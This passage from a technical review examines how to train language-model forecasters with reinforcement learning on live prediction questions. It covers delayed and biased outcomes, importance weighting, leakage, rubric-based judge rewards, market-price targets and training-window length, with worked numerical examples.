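The first comparison would train the same starting model on the same 2,600 questions in shuffled order. If that model did equally well, the improvement would have come from the amount of training rather than from following events in order. To run it properly, the developer would need to have saved the information available on each prediction date, so that the model could make new rollouts in the shuffled order.

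The second run would use 2,600 older resolved questions of the same types, with the same number of updates. If the model trained on these matched the live one, a developer could get the benefit without running a system every evening. Live training would still protect against leakage, but there would be less reason to use fresh questions. Han and colleagues made neither comparison, and even if they had, eight days would be a short time in which to detect a benefit from recent questions.

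#### Reading the market price

Agents in FutureWorld could also read prices on prediction markets and betting sites. Han and colleagues list this as a limitation but note that other forecasting systems allow it too. In the Polymarket experiments described earlier, the market price was much more accurate than the best trained system. A model that learned to find and copy the price could therefore improve a lot without getting any better at weighing evidence. Copying prices would be useful only for questions that already have a market.

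*TimeSeek* (2026), a test of ten models on 150 prediction markets, withholds the market prices so that models don't anchor on them. Prices are harder to remove from search results than from the prompt, because news articles often quote the odds. A developer who can't remove them all can at least report scores separately for questions with and without a market, or train a second model with the known market sites blocked. A gain that appears only on questions with a market would suggest that the model is copying prices.

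### When the rollout is older than the model

On FutureWorld's timetable, the model makes Tuesday's rollouts at 20:00, half an hour before Monday's outcomes arrive and lead to an update. When Tuesday's outcomes arrive on Wednesday, Tuesday's rollouts are therefore one update old. This hardly matters, and the developer could avoid it by making each day's rollouts after the update. That change wouldn't help with a question that takes 90 days to resolve, because daily updates will have made its rollouts 90 updates old by the time the reward arrives.

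Training on old rollouts can push the current model in the wrong direction. Suppose the model made four forecasts on a question in January, 20%, 40%, 60% and 80%, and the question resolves no in April. The 40% forecast scored better than the group's average, so its advantage is +0.14. By April, however, the model would forecast 25%, 30%, 35% and 40% on the same question. In that group, the 40% forecast is the worst, and its advantage is −0.05. Training on the January rollouts would reinforce a forecast that the current model has mostly learned to avoid.

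#### Stored probabilities and importance weights

Importance weights correct for the difference between the model that wrote a rollout and the model now in training. When the old model writes a token, the system stores the probability it gave to that token. At update time, the weight is

current probability ÷ stored probability.

If the old model gave a token a probability of 0.50 and the current model gives it 0.60, the weight is 1.2. The more likely a rollout has become under the current model, the more weight it gets.

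An exact correction multiplies the weights of all the tokens in a rollout, and for long texts the product becomes extreme. If the current model gives each of 1,000 tokens a probability 1% lower than before, the product is about 0.00004. If each is 1% higher, it is about 21,000. A handful of rollouts then dominate the update. The effective number of rollouts is

(sum of weights)² ÷ (sum of squared weights).

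Four rollouts with weights of 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and 3.7 have an effective sample size of 1.2, so the developer is learning from little more than one of them.

GRPO instead uses a separate weight for each token and clips it, typically to between 0.8 and 1.2. A token in a good rollout stops contributing to the update once it has become over 20% more likely than when the rollout was generated, as does a token in a bad rollout once it has become over 20% less likely. Few tokens should reach these limits when rollouts are one update old, but after 90 updates many may have passed them, so fewer of the stored rollout's tokens contribute to training. The standard clip doesn't limit the weight of a token in a bad rollout that has become much more likely, so training on very old rollouts needs an additional cap.

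Clipping keeps the update stable but makes the correction inexact. Weights for single tokens also don't correct for earlier parts of the rollout, including the searches, even if the current model would have searched for something else. If the model has since learned to check a parliament's official calendar before forecasting a vote, but no January rollout did that, reweighting those rollouts can't show whether the habit works.

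Waiting for questions to resolve requires little storage. At 500 questions a day and four rollouts per question, a 90-day wait means keeping 180,000 rollouts. If the model writes 5,000 tokens in each, the token probabilities take up less than 4 gigabytes.

#### Updating less often

If the model is updated weekly, a 90-day rollout is about 13 updates old when its reward arrives, compared with three if the model is updated monthly. Updating less often also lets each update use more questions, about 2,250 for a weekly update at FutureWorld's rate, which averages out more of the luck in individual outcomes.

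But the number of updates is only a rough guide to how much the model has changed. A monthly update that takes as many training steps as 30 daily ones may change the model just as much. A better measure is how much the probabilities of the stored tokens have shifted, which the developer can calculate before training on them. Updating less often helps if it reduces this shift, for example because the developer takes fewer steps on larger batches. The drawback is that the model learns nothing between updates, even from questions that resolved the day after they were asked.

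#### Fresh rollouts from saved information

A third remedy is to store the search results and web pages from the prediction date instead of relying on the original rollout. After the question resolves, the current model makes new rollouts using only that material, and the reward is available immediately. Because these rollouts come from the model in training, they need no correction for age, and the developer can generate more than four of them. The training is no longer live, although the system collected the material live.

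The main difficulty is that saved results only cover the queries the old model made, and the current model may make different ones. The developer can save results for a wider range of queries, or save a whole collection of news and let the model search it freely. The training recipe in *Curating the Future* takes the second approach, using an offline news corpus both to write questions and to supply articles to the forecaster. A news collection leaves out much of what an agent can find on the open web, such as price tables and government calendars.

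Chai, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Time Machine as an Infrastructure for Future-Event Forecasting*, try to avoid the coverage problem by filtering today's web. An agent searches normally, but a language model checks every result before the agent receives it. The filter has the question, the prediction date and the answer, and it removes anything that states or strongly implies the answer or shows signs of a later date. For a question about a football match between Coventry and Leicester, it removed a headline with the score and an interview from two days after the match.

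Chai and colleagues argue that filtering pages by date alone isn't enough. A page of historical share prices can have an old date and still show yesterday's price. Their results suggest that leakage on the open web is large. On 61 past questions, five models scored 25 to 37 points lower out of 100 with the filter on. GPT-5.4, for example, fell from 64.4 to 33.1. The filter may have caused some of that drop by removing legitimate evidence.

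The reported correlation between scores with the filter and scores on live questions is 0.92 across 11 runs. This is weaker evidence than 11 independent runs would provide, because the runs come from five systems, four of which use GPT-5.4, and repeated runs of a system share the same live score from a single week. The result suggests that the filter preserves large differences between systems, but it doesn't establish that the filtered web accurately reproduces the web as it was.

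Chai and colleagues use the filter only for testing. Training with it would add another problem, because the filter has access to the answer. Suppose 100 questions each have one confident article from before the prediction date, and 80 of these articles point to the right outcome. The filter wrongly removes half of the 80 correct articles as leaks but keeps all 20 wrong ones. Of the 60 articles left, 40 are right, so the model learns that such articles are reliable 67% of the time instead of 80%. Leaks that get past the filter make articles look more reliable than they are, and they train the model to search for pages that contain the answer. Search results saved on the prediction date avoid both errors and preserve pages that later disappear or move behind a paywall.

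Saved information does not prevent leakage through the model's weights. Between January and April, the model has trained on other questions, and some of their outcomes may bear on the January question. If that question asked whether a minister would still be in office in April, and the model learned in March that she had resigned, it has an unfair advantage. A newer base model could leak far more. The developer can check for this by comparing the January and April models on the saved questions, before training on them, and on new live questions of the same types. If the Brier score improved by 0.040 on the saved questions but by only 0.005 on the live ones, leakage is the likely reason, and the older rollouts with their importance weights may be safer training data.

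## Handling outcomes that arrive late

A developer who stores every rollout correctly can still bias the training by using each question as soon as it resolves. As the first section showed, a question with a deadline can resolve yes early but usually has to wait to resolve no. Suppose 1,000 questions ask "will X happen within 30 days" and share a prediction date. 20% will resolve yes, with the events spread evenly over the 30 days. About 67 questions will have resolved by day 10 and 193 by day 29, all of them yes. The other 800 will all resolve no on day 30. If the developer updates the model daily, every update in the first four weeks will push its probabilities up.

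### Training on whatever has just resolved

In practice, new questions open every day, which removes part of the problem. Suppose ten 30-day questions open each day. On an average day, two questions from the past month's batches resolve yes, and eight from the batch that opened 30 days ago resolve no. The yes share among newly resolved questions is therefore 20%, the same as among all questions.

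The prediction dates are still uneven. Of the 300 questions that resolve in June, 60 resolve yes, and about 30 of those have prediction dates in June. No question with a June prediction date has had time to resolve no, so all the June-dated questions in the training set resolve yes, compared with only 11% of the 270 dated in May. A model could learn to raise its forecast whenever the news in the prompt looks recent, which is another case of leakage through the choice of questions.

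If the number of questions is growing, the yes share is wrong too. The no outcomes come from the small batches of a full term ago, whereas many of the yes outcomes come from larger, more recent ones. If volume grows by a factor g over the length of a question and the true yes-rate is b, the yes share among newly resolved questions is

bA ÷ (bA + 1 − b), where A = (g − 1)/ln g.

The table applies this to a true yes-rate of 20%.

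| Question volume | Yes share, 30-day questions | Yes share, 90-day questions |
|---|---|---|
| Steady | 20.0% | 20.0% |
| Doubles every 90 days | 22.0% | 26.5% |
| Doubles every 30 days | 26.5% | 45.7% |
| Halves every 30 days | 15.3% | 9.5% |

For a model that learns only the yes-rate, a yes share of 26.5% adds 0.004 to the expected Brier score, which hardly matters. A yes share of 45.7% adds 0.066, more than three times the improvement Turtel and colleagues got from training GPT-OSS-120B. The risk is highest for a young project that is adding sources quickly and asking questions that take a long time to resolve.

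### Waiting, weighting and modelling the delay

The simplest remedy is to train on a question only after its scheduled close date, even if it resolves sooner. In the 30-day example, a question that resolves yes on day 5 waits another 25 days. Yes questions wait 15 extra days on average, but they make up only a fifth of the total, so the average wait across all questions rises only from 27 days to 30.

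The developer also has to keep looking for answers after the close date. FutureWorld drops any question whose outcome it can't retrieve the next evening. If its search found 90% of yes outcomes but only 58% of no outcomes, a true yes-rate of 20% would appear as 28% among the questions it kept.

Waiting is impractical for a question that closes in 2030, so a developer may want to use some outcomes early and weight them. If growth in question volume is the only problem, dividing each question's weight by the number of questions asked on its prediction date is enough. If volume doubles every 30 days, a no from 30 days ago then counts twice as much as a yes from today, and the yes share returns to 20%.

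Weights can also correct for yes and no questions resolving at different rates, provided that both outcomes can arrive early. An early no might come from a candidate withdrawing from a race or a team going out of a tournament. Suppose that after ten days 60% of the eventual yes questions have resolved, but only 20% of the eventual no questions. Of 1,000 questions with a 20% yes-rate, 120 have resolved yes and 160 no, a yes share of 43%. Weighting each yes by 1/0.6 and each no by 1/0.2 restores the totals to 200 yes and 800 no. The unequal weights add noise, and by the formula for effective sample size in the previous section, the 280 questions count as about 231. This method fails if a no can't arrive before the deadline, because there are then no early no outcomes to weight.

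A third remedy comes from advertising. Someone who clicks on an advertisement may buy the product weeks later, so a click without a purchase isn't yet a failure. Chapelle (2014), in *Modeling Delayed Feedback in Display Advertising*, fits one model for the probability p that a purchase ever follows and another for how long it takes. If delays follow an exponential distribution with rate λ, the probability of seeing no purchase after e days is

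1 − p + p·exp(−λe).

The first part, 1 − p, covers people who will never buy, and the rest covers people who will buy but haven't yet. If events are evenly spread instead of following exponential delays, 933 of the 1,000 questions above are still open on day 10, and 133 of those will resolve yes. The model would therefore give each open question a 14.3% chance of resolving yes instead of counting it as a no.

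The weakness is that early data can fit several explanations. The 67 early outcomes fit both a 20% yes-rate with evenly spread events and a 10% yes-rate with two thirds of the events in the first ten days. To choose between them, the developer needs similar questions that have already closed, and must assume that the delays haven't changed since. The 14.3% figure is an average over all the open questions, so using it as a training target mostly teaches the model a base rate. For questions that close within about three months, waiting for the outcomes is simpler and safer.

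### How much delay costs in theory

Online-learning theory measures the effect of delay through regret, the forecaster's total loss minus the loss of the best fixed forecasting rule in hindsight. Without delay, standard methods keep regret proportional to √T after T rounds, even if an adversary chooses the outcomes. *Online Learning under Delayed Feedback* (Joulani, György and Szepesvári, 2013) showed that delay multiplies regret when an adversary chooses the outcomes, but only adds to it when they come from a fixed random process.

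To see where the multiplication comes from, suppose each outcome arrives d rounds late. The developer could run d + 1 copies of the learner in rotation, so that each copy gets its feedback before its next turn. Each copy handles T/(d + 1) rounds, so the total regret is proportional to

(d + 1) × √(T/(d + 1)) = √((d + 1)T).

With one question a day and a 90-day delay, regret is about 9.5 times what it would be without the delay, and the learner needs 91 times as many rounds to reach the same average regret.

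If the questions instead come from a fixed random process, the extra regret is roughly the number of forecasts awaiting outcomes times the loss on each. Suppose a forecaster answers one question a day, and its Brier score is 0.02 worse than it could be until feedback starts after 90 days. The delay causes a one-time loss of 1.8, which averages 0.005 per question over 360 days and about 0.0005 over ten years.

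Delays also vary between questions. In *Online Learning with Adversarial Delays*, Quanrud and Khashabi (2015) found that worst-case regret grows with the square root of the sum of all delays. If 50 questions resolve after one day and 50 after 90 days, the slow ones account for 4,500 of the 4,550 days of delay.

These results don't carry over directly to a language model. The worst-case bounds assume that the loss is convex in whatever the learner adjusts, and the Brier score is convex in the forecast but not in a neural network's weights. Comparison with one fixed rule is also a poor standard when the world changes and the best rule changes with it. The result for random outcomes no longer holds if the delay depends on the outcome, as it does when yes outcomes arrive first. *Stochastic Multi-Armed Bandits with Unrestricted Delay Distributions* (Lancewicki et al., 2021) studies such delays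 for a learner choosing among options with unknown payoffs. A cautious learner can bound the yes-rate by counting every missing outcome first as a no and then as a yes, but on day 10 of the 30-day example the bounds are 6.7% and 100%.

#### Why quick questions may not help with slow ones

Training only on questions that resolve the next day would avoid the delay, but it would barely penalize a model for forecasting 0% on unlikely events, an error that matters much more on longer questions. Suppose a government minister has a 0.2% chance of leaving office on any given day. Forecasting 0% on the next-day question adds only 0.000004 to the expected Brier score, compared with forecasting the true probability, and 500 such questions contain one departure on average. Over 90 days, the chance of a departure is 16.5%, and forecasting 0% adds 0.027.

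Slow questions can also require different evidence from quick ones. Tomorrow's temperature depends mostly on today's weather, but whether a trade agreement is reached within six months depends on negotiations, votes and deadlines that rarely matter for next-day questions. Quick questions can still teach a model to use its search tool, read resolution criteria and avoid extreme overconfidence. A developer who cares about slow questions should keep some out of training and check whether scores on them improve too.

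### Scoring the reasoning

Some developers train only on actual outcomes, despite the delay. *Future-as-Label* (Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues, 2026) bases the whole reward on outcomes recorded after resolution. A LessWrong post of the same name about the study reports that this improved the Brier score of Qwen3-32B by 27% on Metaculus questions and halved its calibration error. The study used old news for training, so the outcomes already existed. Live training has to wait for outcomes, so several groups have looked for a reward that is available before the question resolves.

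One option is to have another language model grade the forecaster's reasoning. Chai, Liao and colleagues (2026) trained a 35-billion-parameter model, DeepForecaster, this way in *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting*. The model researches a question in segments. At the end of a segment, it summarizes its current probabilities, evidence, past searches and remaining tasks, and the software deletes the raw search results so that they don't fill the context.

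A judge, GLM-5.2, then grades each segment without knowing the outcome. It uses a rubric with five headings: search, evidence, inference, probability and history, the last meaning the accuracy of the running summary. Each heading has three criteria worth 0, 1 or 2 points. If U is the total divided by the maximum of 30, the reward is

U if the segment has no serious violation, and −1 if it has one.

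Serious violations include inventing facts, distorting the summary and forecasting for the wrong date. A segment with 22 points scores 0.73, or −1 if it contains an invented fact.

#### Do reasoning errors matter?

Chai and colleagues justify this approach by checking 150 rollouts from leading agents on 30 live Polymarket questions for reasoning errors. Rollouts with errors picked the right outcome about as often as those without. They conclude that outcomes can't reveal reasoning errors, so outcome rewards may reinforce flawed reasoning that happened to give the right answer.

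Another possible explanation is that the errors they looked for have little effect on forecasts. In that case, removing them would make the reasoning tidier without improving the probabilities. The check is too small to show which explanation is right. Rollouts on the same question share one outcome, so an accuracy of 75% has a standard error of up to eight percentage points. The check also counts only which side of 50% a forecast fell on, so it misses errors that turn a reasonable 60% into an overconfident 95%.

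#### Results and their precision

The model first learned to imitate rollouts on 1,646 questions through supervised fine-tuning. GLM-5.2 had screened the rollouts for invented facts and similar faults, but not for whether the forecasts were right. Two versions of the model were then trained with reinforcement learning on another 680 questions. One used GRPO, which compares each reward with a group average, and the other used proximal policy optimization (PPO), which compares it with a learned estimate. Training ended on August 25, before the test questions opened on Polymarket. The table shows the Brier scores.

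| Stage | Polymarket, 126 questions | ForecastBench, 229 questions |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained, ordinary search agent | 0.221 | 0.198 |
| Untrained, with running summaries | 0.193 | no result |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 0.162 | 0.192 |
| After rubric rewards with GRPO | 0.160 | 0.176 |
| After rubric rewards with PPO | 0.147 | 0.151 |
| Market price | 0.134 | no result |

On Polymarket, most of the improvement came before PPO with the rubric rewards. The running summaries and the fine-tuning together lowered the score by 0.059, and PPO lowered it by another 0.015. If the difference between two models' scores has a standard deviation of 0.10 across questions, as assumed earlier, the standard error of the mean difference on 126 questions is 0.009. The gain from PPO is then less than two standard errors, and the final model's lead over the much larger DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which scored 0.153,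 is less than one standard error.

The ForecastBench result is stronger, with a further gain of 0.041 from PPO on 229 questions. However, the test includes only questions that had resolved by September 16, so it provides little evidence about questions that take longer to resolve. Some of the market questions may also be in the set only because they resolved early.

The same rubric was less dependable without the running summaries, when each rollout received a single grade. PPO then left the ForecastBench score almost unchanged (0.197) and worsened the Polymarket score, while GRPO improved both. None of these comparisons included a version that used outcomes as the reward, which is the comparison a developer most needs. The 680 training questions have since resolved, so that version could now be trained from the same starting model.

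#### What a judge cannot correct

A judge model can check whether the evidence supports a forecast, but not how often such evidence turns out to be right. In the earlier example, a government lost its majority and began missing its published dates for votes. A rollout that finds the official calendar, confirms the date with two newspapers and forecasts 90% deserves high marks on every heading of the rubric, yet only half of those votes now happen on time. Outcome rewards would lower the forecast after enough votes missed their dates. Rubric-based rewards would keep favoring the 90% forecast until the judge model received information about the change from another source.

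The judge may also reward traits unrelated to accuracy. After rubric training, average responses grew from 41,400 tokens to 47,100 with PPO and 51,500 with GRPO. The longer reasoning might be more careful, or the judge might score longer responses higher regardless of quality.

Chai and colleagues prove that grading segments can give the same average update as outcome rewards with less noise. The proof requires each segment's reward to equal the change in the expected final score. For example, if a segment improves the expected Brier score from 0.21 to 0.17, its reward should be 0.04. Their rubric doesn't ensure this, since a well-written segment that finds nothing useful can still score 0.8. They also show that an imperfect rubric keeps an advantage if its errors are small enough, but they don't measure their own rubric's errors.

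More data also weakens the argument for the rubric, because averaging over more questions reduces noise but not systematic error. Suppose the update from a single question has a variance of 1 with outcome rewards, and a variance of 0.36 and a constant error of 0.3 with the rubric. The mean squared error for one question is then 1 with outcome rewards and 0.45 with the rubric, while for 100 independent questions it is 0.01 and 0.094. Under these assumptions, outcome rewards have the lower error from about eight questions onward, but the developer has to wait for the questions to resolve.

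The test results are a better defence of training with a judge, because they are based on outcomes. DeepForecaster with PPO was right on all 26 of its Polymarket forecasts with at least 90% confidence, though a forecaster who is right 95% of the time would do the same about a quarter of the time. The model also scored better than its own judge, which got 0.174 on Polymarket as an ordinary search agent. So a judge can provide useful training without being the better forecaster.

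#### Choosing the rubric by past outcomes

UniPat AI scores the reasoning of its forecasting model, EchoZ-1.0, without waiting for the forecast events to happen, according to the startup's press release (2026). To try to tie the scores to accuracy, the company grades several models' reasoning on candidate criteria and favors the criteria that produce a ranking closest to one based on real outcomes. Machine Heart's article *Echo* adds that language models write the candidate criteria, that grades run from 1 to 5, and that the search for criteria is separate for each topic. The politics rubric has 20 criteria, including whether the model notices that an expected event has failed to occur.

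This lets outcomes influence training, but only indirectly. A criterion can match the ranking because better models happen to share a trait. For example, if stronger models write longer answers, a criterion that rewards length will match the ranking well, but training a weak model to write more won't improve its forecasts.

Searching through many candidate rubrics raises the risk of choosing one that matches the model ranking only by chance. UniPat's public leaderboard has 12 models. If the search uses a ranking of that size, about one random rubric in 100 will reach a rank correlation of 0.67, so a search through 1,000 useless rubrics would find about ten that look good. UniPat could check for this by choosing rubrics on one group of models and testing them on another.

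UniPat AI argues that training on past outcomes rewards lucky guesses and punishes good analysis when an unlikely event occurs. It cites its model's first place on its own leaderboard, with an Elo rating of 1034.2 against 1032.2 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. On the usual Elo scale, a two-point lead means winning 50.3% of comparisons. The company has published the underlying forecasts and reports that the ranking holds when the scoring settings change, but neither shows that the rubric caused the result.

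Machine Heart also reports that EchoZ had a better Brier score than human traders on 63.2% of political questions. That win rate doesn't establish that EchoZ was more accurate on average, because it ignores the size of the losses. Suppose each event has an 80% chance of happening, the market's forecast is 80% and a model's is 90%. The model scores better on the 80% of questions where the event happens, but its average Brier score is 0.17, worse than the market's 0.16.

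### Market prices as targets

A developer can also avoid waiting by rewarding the model for matching the current price on a prediction market. If the price is 30%, the developer can use 0.30 in place of the unknown 0 or 1. In the first section's example of an event with a 30% chance, the update favoured the best of four rollouts only on average, and a single outcome could favour the worst. With 0.30 as the target, each rollout always gets the advantage it would otherwise get only on average.

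Levy (2025) tried this on the 512 Polymarket markets with the most trading in an Oxford master's thesis, *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting*. Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters received a short news summary and a reward based on cross-entropy, which is the logarithmic score with the market price in place of the outcome. After one pass through the questions, the 1.5-billion-parameter model improved from −1.66 to −0.42, where higher is better. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a much larger model without this training, scored −0.62. With longer summaries, Claude improved considerably more than the small models did.

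All these scores measure agreement with market prices, not with outcomes, so they don't show that the trained models predict events better than Claude, although that is likely if the prices were accurate.

#### Are real outcomes too noisy?

Levy also built an artificial test of learning from random outcomes. He took school mathematics problems with answers between 25 and 75 and trained versions of a small model on them. He rewarded one version for being close to the true answer. For another, he treated the answer as a probability, so an answer of 40 became 100 with 40% probability and 0 otherwise, and he rewarded the model for being close to that result. He rewarded a control version only for using the right format.

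After 512 problems, the model trained on true answers was right about 75% of the time, the control about 67.5% and the model trained on random results about 65%. Levy concluded that the noise was harmful and that training can be orders of magnitude faster when the probabilities are known. When he trained models on real outcomes from Manifold and Metaculus, they ended up answering 50% to every question.

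The noise is real, but these experiments exaggerate its effect. Levy used standard GRPO, which distorts probabilities because it divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, as the first section explained. In a note added in October 2026, Levy writes that he regrets keeping this step and that it weakens his outcome-based results. The collapse to 50% also points to a fault in the training, because even with noisy outcomes, 50% is the best constant answer only if half the questions resolve yes.

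Models probably learn faster per question from market prices, but other groups have trained them successfully on outcomes. In 2025, Turtel and colleagues reported much better calibration and estimated that betting on their model's forecasts would have returned over 10% across the Polymarket test questions.

#### Copying the market's mistakes

A model trained on market prices learns the market's errors along with the useful information in them. If events priced at 5% happen only 2% of the time, the model learns to forecast 5%, and further training on prices won't correct it. If traders are too optimistic about a whole topic, the model will be too. In principle, a model trained on outcomes could learn to correct these errors and beat the market.

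The price and the evidence also have to date from the same time. In one of Levy's examples, the question is whether Israel or Iran would break their ceasefire by July 11, 2025, but the summary dates from October 6. The summary wrongly stated that the market had resolved yes, and the model answered 100% when the price was 0.6%. Levy replies that this isn't leakage, because the market and the model had the same information. He is right, but a market whose deadline passed months ago tests the model's ability to read a summary rather than to forecast.

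Levy also found the exact price or a close figure in eight of 1,024 summaries, four of them in the set behind the main results. He calculates that these four could change the gap between two models by at most 0.039, averaged over 512 questions. If the final scores cover only the 128 validation questions and all four summaries belong to that group, the limit is 0.156, still less than the gap of about 0.2 between the trained models and Claude. He didn't separate training and validation questions by date, so the model may have learned something about one market from the price of a related one, though he says that in his experience this makes no difference.

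The argument for training on prices is that markets are the most accurate source available. In the Polymarket experiments described earlier, a model that matched the market's forecasts would have clearly beaten the best trained system. This argument holds only while the model is less accurate than the market, and only for questions with actively traded markets. A sensible compromise is to train on prices first and switch to outcomes as they arrive.

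### Learning from revised forecasts

A model can also forecast the same question repeatedly when it stays open for months. In *Harnessing Pre-Resolution Signals for Future Prediction Agents*, Wei, Gao and colleagues (2026) use the differences between these forecasts to find mistakes before the outcome is known. Their system, Milkyway, keeps a short list of instructions for each question and leaves the model's weights unchanged. The instructions cover which factors to follow, how to check evidence and when to stay uncertain. They can't include a forecast or facts about the case. After each forecast, the system writes a note in a fixed format. A language model then compares the notes and may make one small set of edits to the instructions.

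In a test of whether the instructions help, models forecast FutureWorld questions daily from four days to one day before resolution. Depending on the run, the models kept nothing, free-form notes or the structured instructions between attempts. The table shows how many points each score rose over that period.

| Model and date | Questions | Nothing kept | Free-form notes | Structured instructions |
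|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, May 5 | 35 | +0.9 | +6.0 | +14.0 |
| GPT-5.4, May 6 | 28 | +7.8 | +7.8 | +16.9 |
| Qwen3.5, May 6 | 28 | +3.7 | not run | +13.0 |
| GLM-5.1, May 6 | 28 | +4.5 | not run | +15.5 |

The structured instructions did best each time, but with 28 questions, a nine-point advantage equals getting two or three more questions fully right. Three of the four rows also come from the same day, so they are not independent.

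One question in the study was about a measure of migration into Hebei province, and the answer turned out to be 4.48. Milkyway first forecast 35.20, because it had found the wrong statistic, and then 5.46, 5.23 and 5.24. Its instructions were to distrust the ranking pages and use the live page for inbound migration. Wei and colleagues credit the instructions for the improvement, but the large correction came at the second attempt, and by their own timetable no instruction could affect a forecast before the third. The instructions therefore didn't lead the model to the right page, though they may have helped it keep using that page.

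The version with free-form notes forecast 27.1, 28.1, 27.1 and 27.3. These forecasts were consistent but badly wrong, so the error would show only when they were compared with the outcome, not with one another. This matters more if a developer trains the model's weights, using its later forecasts as targets for its earlier ones. If the forecasts made a week before the close date are ten points too high, the model will learn to make its earlier forecasts ten points too high as well.

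Wei and colleagues answer that the edits are provisional. Once a question resolves, the system checks its instructions against the outcome and keeps, revises or drops them. The researchers don't measure how well this check works, or whether instructions from one question help with another. For now, the method is a way to improve forecasts on a long-running question while it is open, and the model's weights still have to be trained on something else.

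### Checking an early reward against outcomes

A developer who trained without outcomes can still use them to test the early reward once they arrive. For each question, the developer compares the Brier scores of the rollouts that received the highest and lowest early rewards. With 680 questions, as in DeepForecaster's reinforcement learning, and a standard deviation of 0.10 for the difference, an average advantage of 0.008 would be two standard errors. If the highest-rated rollouts show no advantage, the reward is probably improving the model's style rather than its accuracy.

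Ideally the developer would repeat this for each topic, since a judge that is useful on elections may be useless on sport. With 100 questions in a topic, an advantage would have to be at least 0.02 to reach two standard errors, and it may take most of a year to collect that many outcomes on questions that resolve slowly.

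## Choosing which resolved questions to train on, and in what order

A developer has to decide how far back the training questions should go. Last week's questions reflect current conditions, but there are few of them, so luck strongly affects what the model learns. Using a year of questions averages out the luck, but some of those questions reflect conditions that no longer hold. The developer also has to decide what order to put the questions in and whether to use any of them twice.

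### How long a window?

The simplest thing to estimate from past questions is a yes-rate. Suppose it is near 0.20 and 300 questions resolve each week. The average outcome over a window of w weeks has a variance of 0.2 × 0.8 ÷ 300w. If the yes-rate moves steadily by d a week, the average question in the window is w/2 weeks old, so the estimate is out of date by dw/2. The expected squared error is therefore

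0.16/(300w) + (dw/2)².

A longer window reduces the first term and increases the second. The sum is smallest when w³ = 0.32/(300d²). The best window is therefore about 2 weeks if the rate moves by one percentage point a week (d = 0.01) and about 10 weeks if it moves by a tenth of a point a week (d = 0.001). The table shows the typical error in percentage points, which is the square root of the sum.

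| Window | Drift of 1 point a week | Drift of 0.1 points a week |
|---|---|---|
| 1 week | 2.4 | 2.3 |
| 2 weeks | 1.9 | 1.6 |
| 4 weeks | 2.3 | 1.2 |
| 10 weeks | 5.1 | 0.9 |
| 26 weeks | 13.0 | 1.4 |

If a forecaster answers every question with the estimated rate, the squared error adds directly to its expected Brier score. With the faster drift, a 26-week window adds 0.017, which would cancel most of the 0.021 improvement from training GPT-OSS-120B described in the first section.

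The drift is hard to measure because one week's yes-rate has a standard error of 2.3 points. A drift of one point a week becomes clear after about eight weeks, but a drift of a tenth of a point a week is barely detectable after six months. The window's length doesn't have to be exact, though. A window half the best length raises the typical error by 19%, and one twice the best length raises it by 29%.

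The formula also assumes that the questions are independent. If they come in groups of ten with a correlation of 0.2, as in the FutureWorld example, 300 questions provide about as much evidence as 107, and the best windows lengthen to about 3 and 14 weeks. Delay shortens the best windows. If every question takes 30 days to resolve, the newest outcome belongs to a question asked a month ago, so the best windows are about 1 and 8 weeks, and the typical errors rise to 5.3 and 1.2 points. When drift is fast and questions resolve slowly, most of the error comes from the wait, and changing the window can't remove that part.

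Real changes are often sudden. Five weeks after a jump of ten points, a 10-week window is still five points off, while a 2-week window has caught up. *Non-stationary Stochastic Optimization* (Besbes, Gur and Zeevi, 2013) covers both sudden and gradual change with a variation budget, which limits how much the loss from each possible decision can change over the whole period. A single jump of ten points uses up a similar amount of the budget to ten weeks of drift at one point a week. Besbes and colleagues call the extra loss compared with an unchanging world the "price of non-stationarity". In the example, a year of data would reduce the squared error to 0.00001 if the yes-rate stayed fixed. With a drift of one point a week, the best window leaves a squared error of about 0.00036, and more years of data don't reduce it.

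### Long windows for skills, short windows for rates

A language model learns more from its training questions than how often they resolve yes. It may also learn to read resolution criteria closely, discount rumours or notice how little time remains before a deadline. These skills probably change much more slowly than the share of questions that resolve yes in a given month. By the arithmetic above, a tenfold reduction in drift makes the best window 4.6 times longer, so the best window for learning skills is longer than the best window for learning that share. This is an inference from a simple model of drift, and none of the training experiments discussed here tests it directly.

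Noise also makes short windows risky for training a whole model. Levy repeated his artificial test on mathematics problems with new random outcomes each time. After 512 problems, accuracy varied between runs with a standard deviation of about 2.5 percentage points. His use of standard GRPO may have affected the amount of variation, but when a model is trained on a few hundred recent questions, some of the change in it is likely to come from luck.

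Chandak and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-8B kept improving as they trained it on larger subsets of their roughly 52,000 questions. The training questions resolved over 16 months and the test questions came from the next four months, so the benefits of more questions evidently outweighed any harm from including older ones. But they varied only the number of questions, not their age. To measure the effect of age, a developer could train one model on 10,000 questions from the past three months and another on 10,000 similar questions from a year earlier. Thomas and colleagues, who studied text prediction and other tasks, conclude that recent training data can improve performance in the near future but isn't always the best choice. They recommend testing candidate training sets on examples from the domain where the model will be used.

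The developer could train on a year or more of questions, estimate current yes-rates from the last few weeks, and adjust the forecasts with the odds correction described earlier, if its assumptions hold. The developer could also put the recent yes-rate for each type of question in the prompt during training. The model could then learn to start from whatever rate is in the prompt, and the developer could update that rate every week without retraining.

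Estimating a separate rate for each topic requires longer windows because each topic has less data. If the 300 weekly questions divide evenly among ten topics, the best windows become about 5 and 22 weeks. For small topics, the developer may do better by averaging the topic's own rate with the overall rate.

### One pass in date order

Turtel and colleagues trained strictly in date order, with a single pass, in their 2025 experiments. They used a 14-billion-parameter model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, and 10,000 questions from Polymarket. In a second set of runs, they mixed in 100,000 automatically generated questions and sorted the whole collection by date. (The paper's conclusion gives the total as 100,000, of which 90,000 were generated.)

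Their best Brier score, the 0.190 given in the first section, came from training on the larger set and averaging seven forecasts per question. A model trained with the same algorithm on only the 10,000 market questions scored 0.199. The two results differ in both training data and averaging, so they don't show how much the generated questions helped. The 95% intervals also overlap, at 0.187–0.211 for the smaller set and 0.178–0.203 for the larger.

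Longer training made both extreme forecasts and gibberish more likely. For the run on the larger set, Turtel and colleagues penalized gibberish, passages in the wrong language and answers without an explanation. With these penalties, 13.1% of forecasts were below 10% or above 90%, compared with 39.3% under standard GRPO without them. Some ungrammatical phrases remained.

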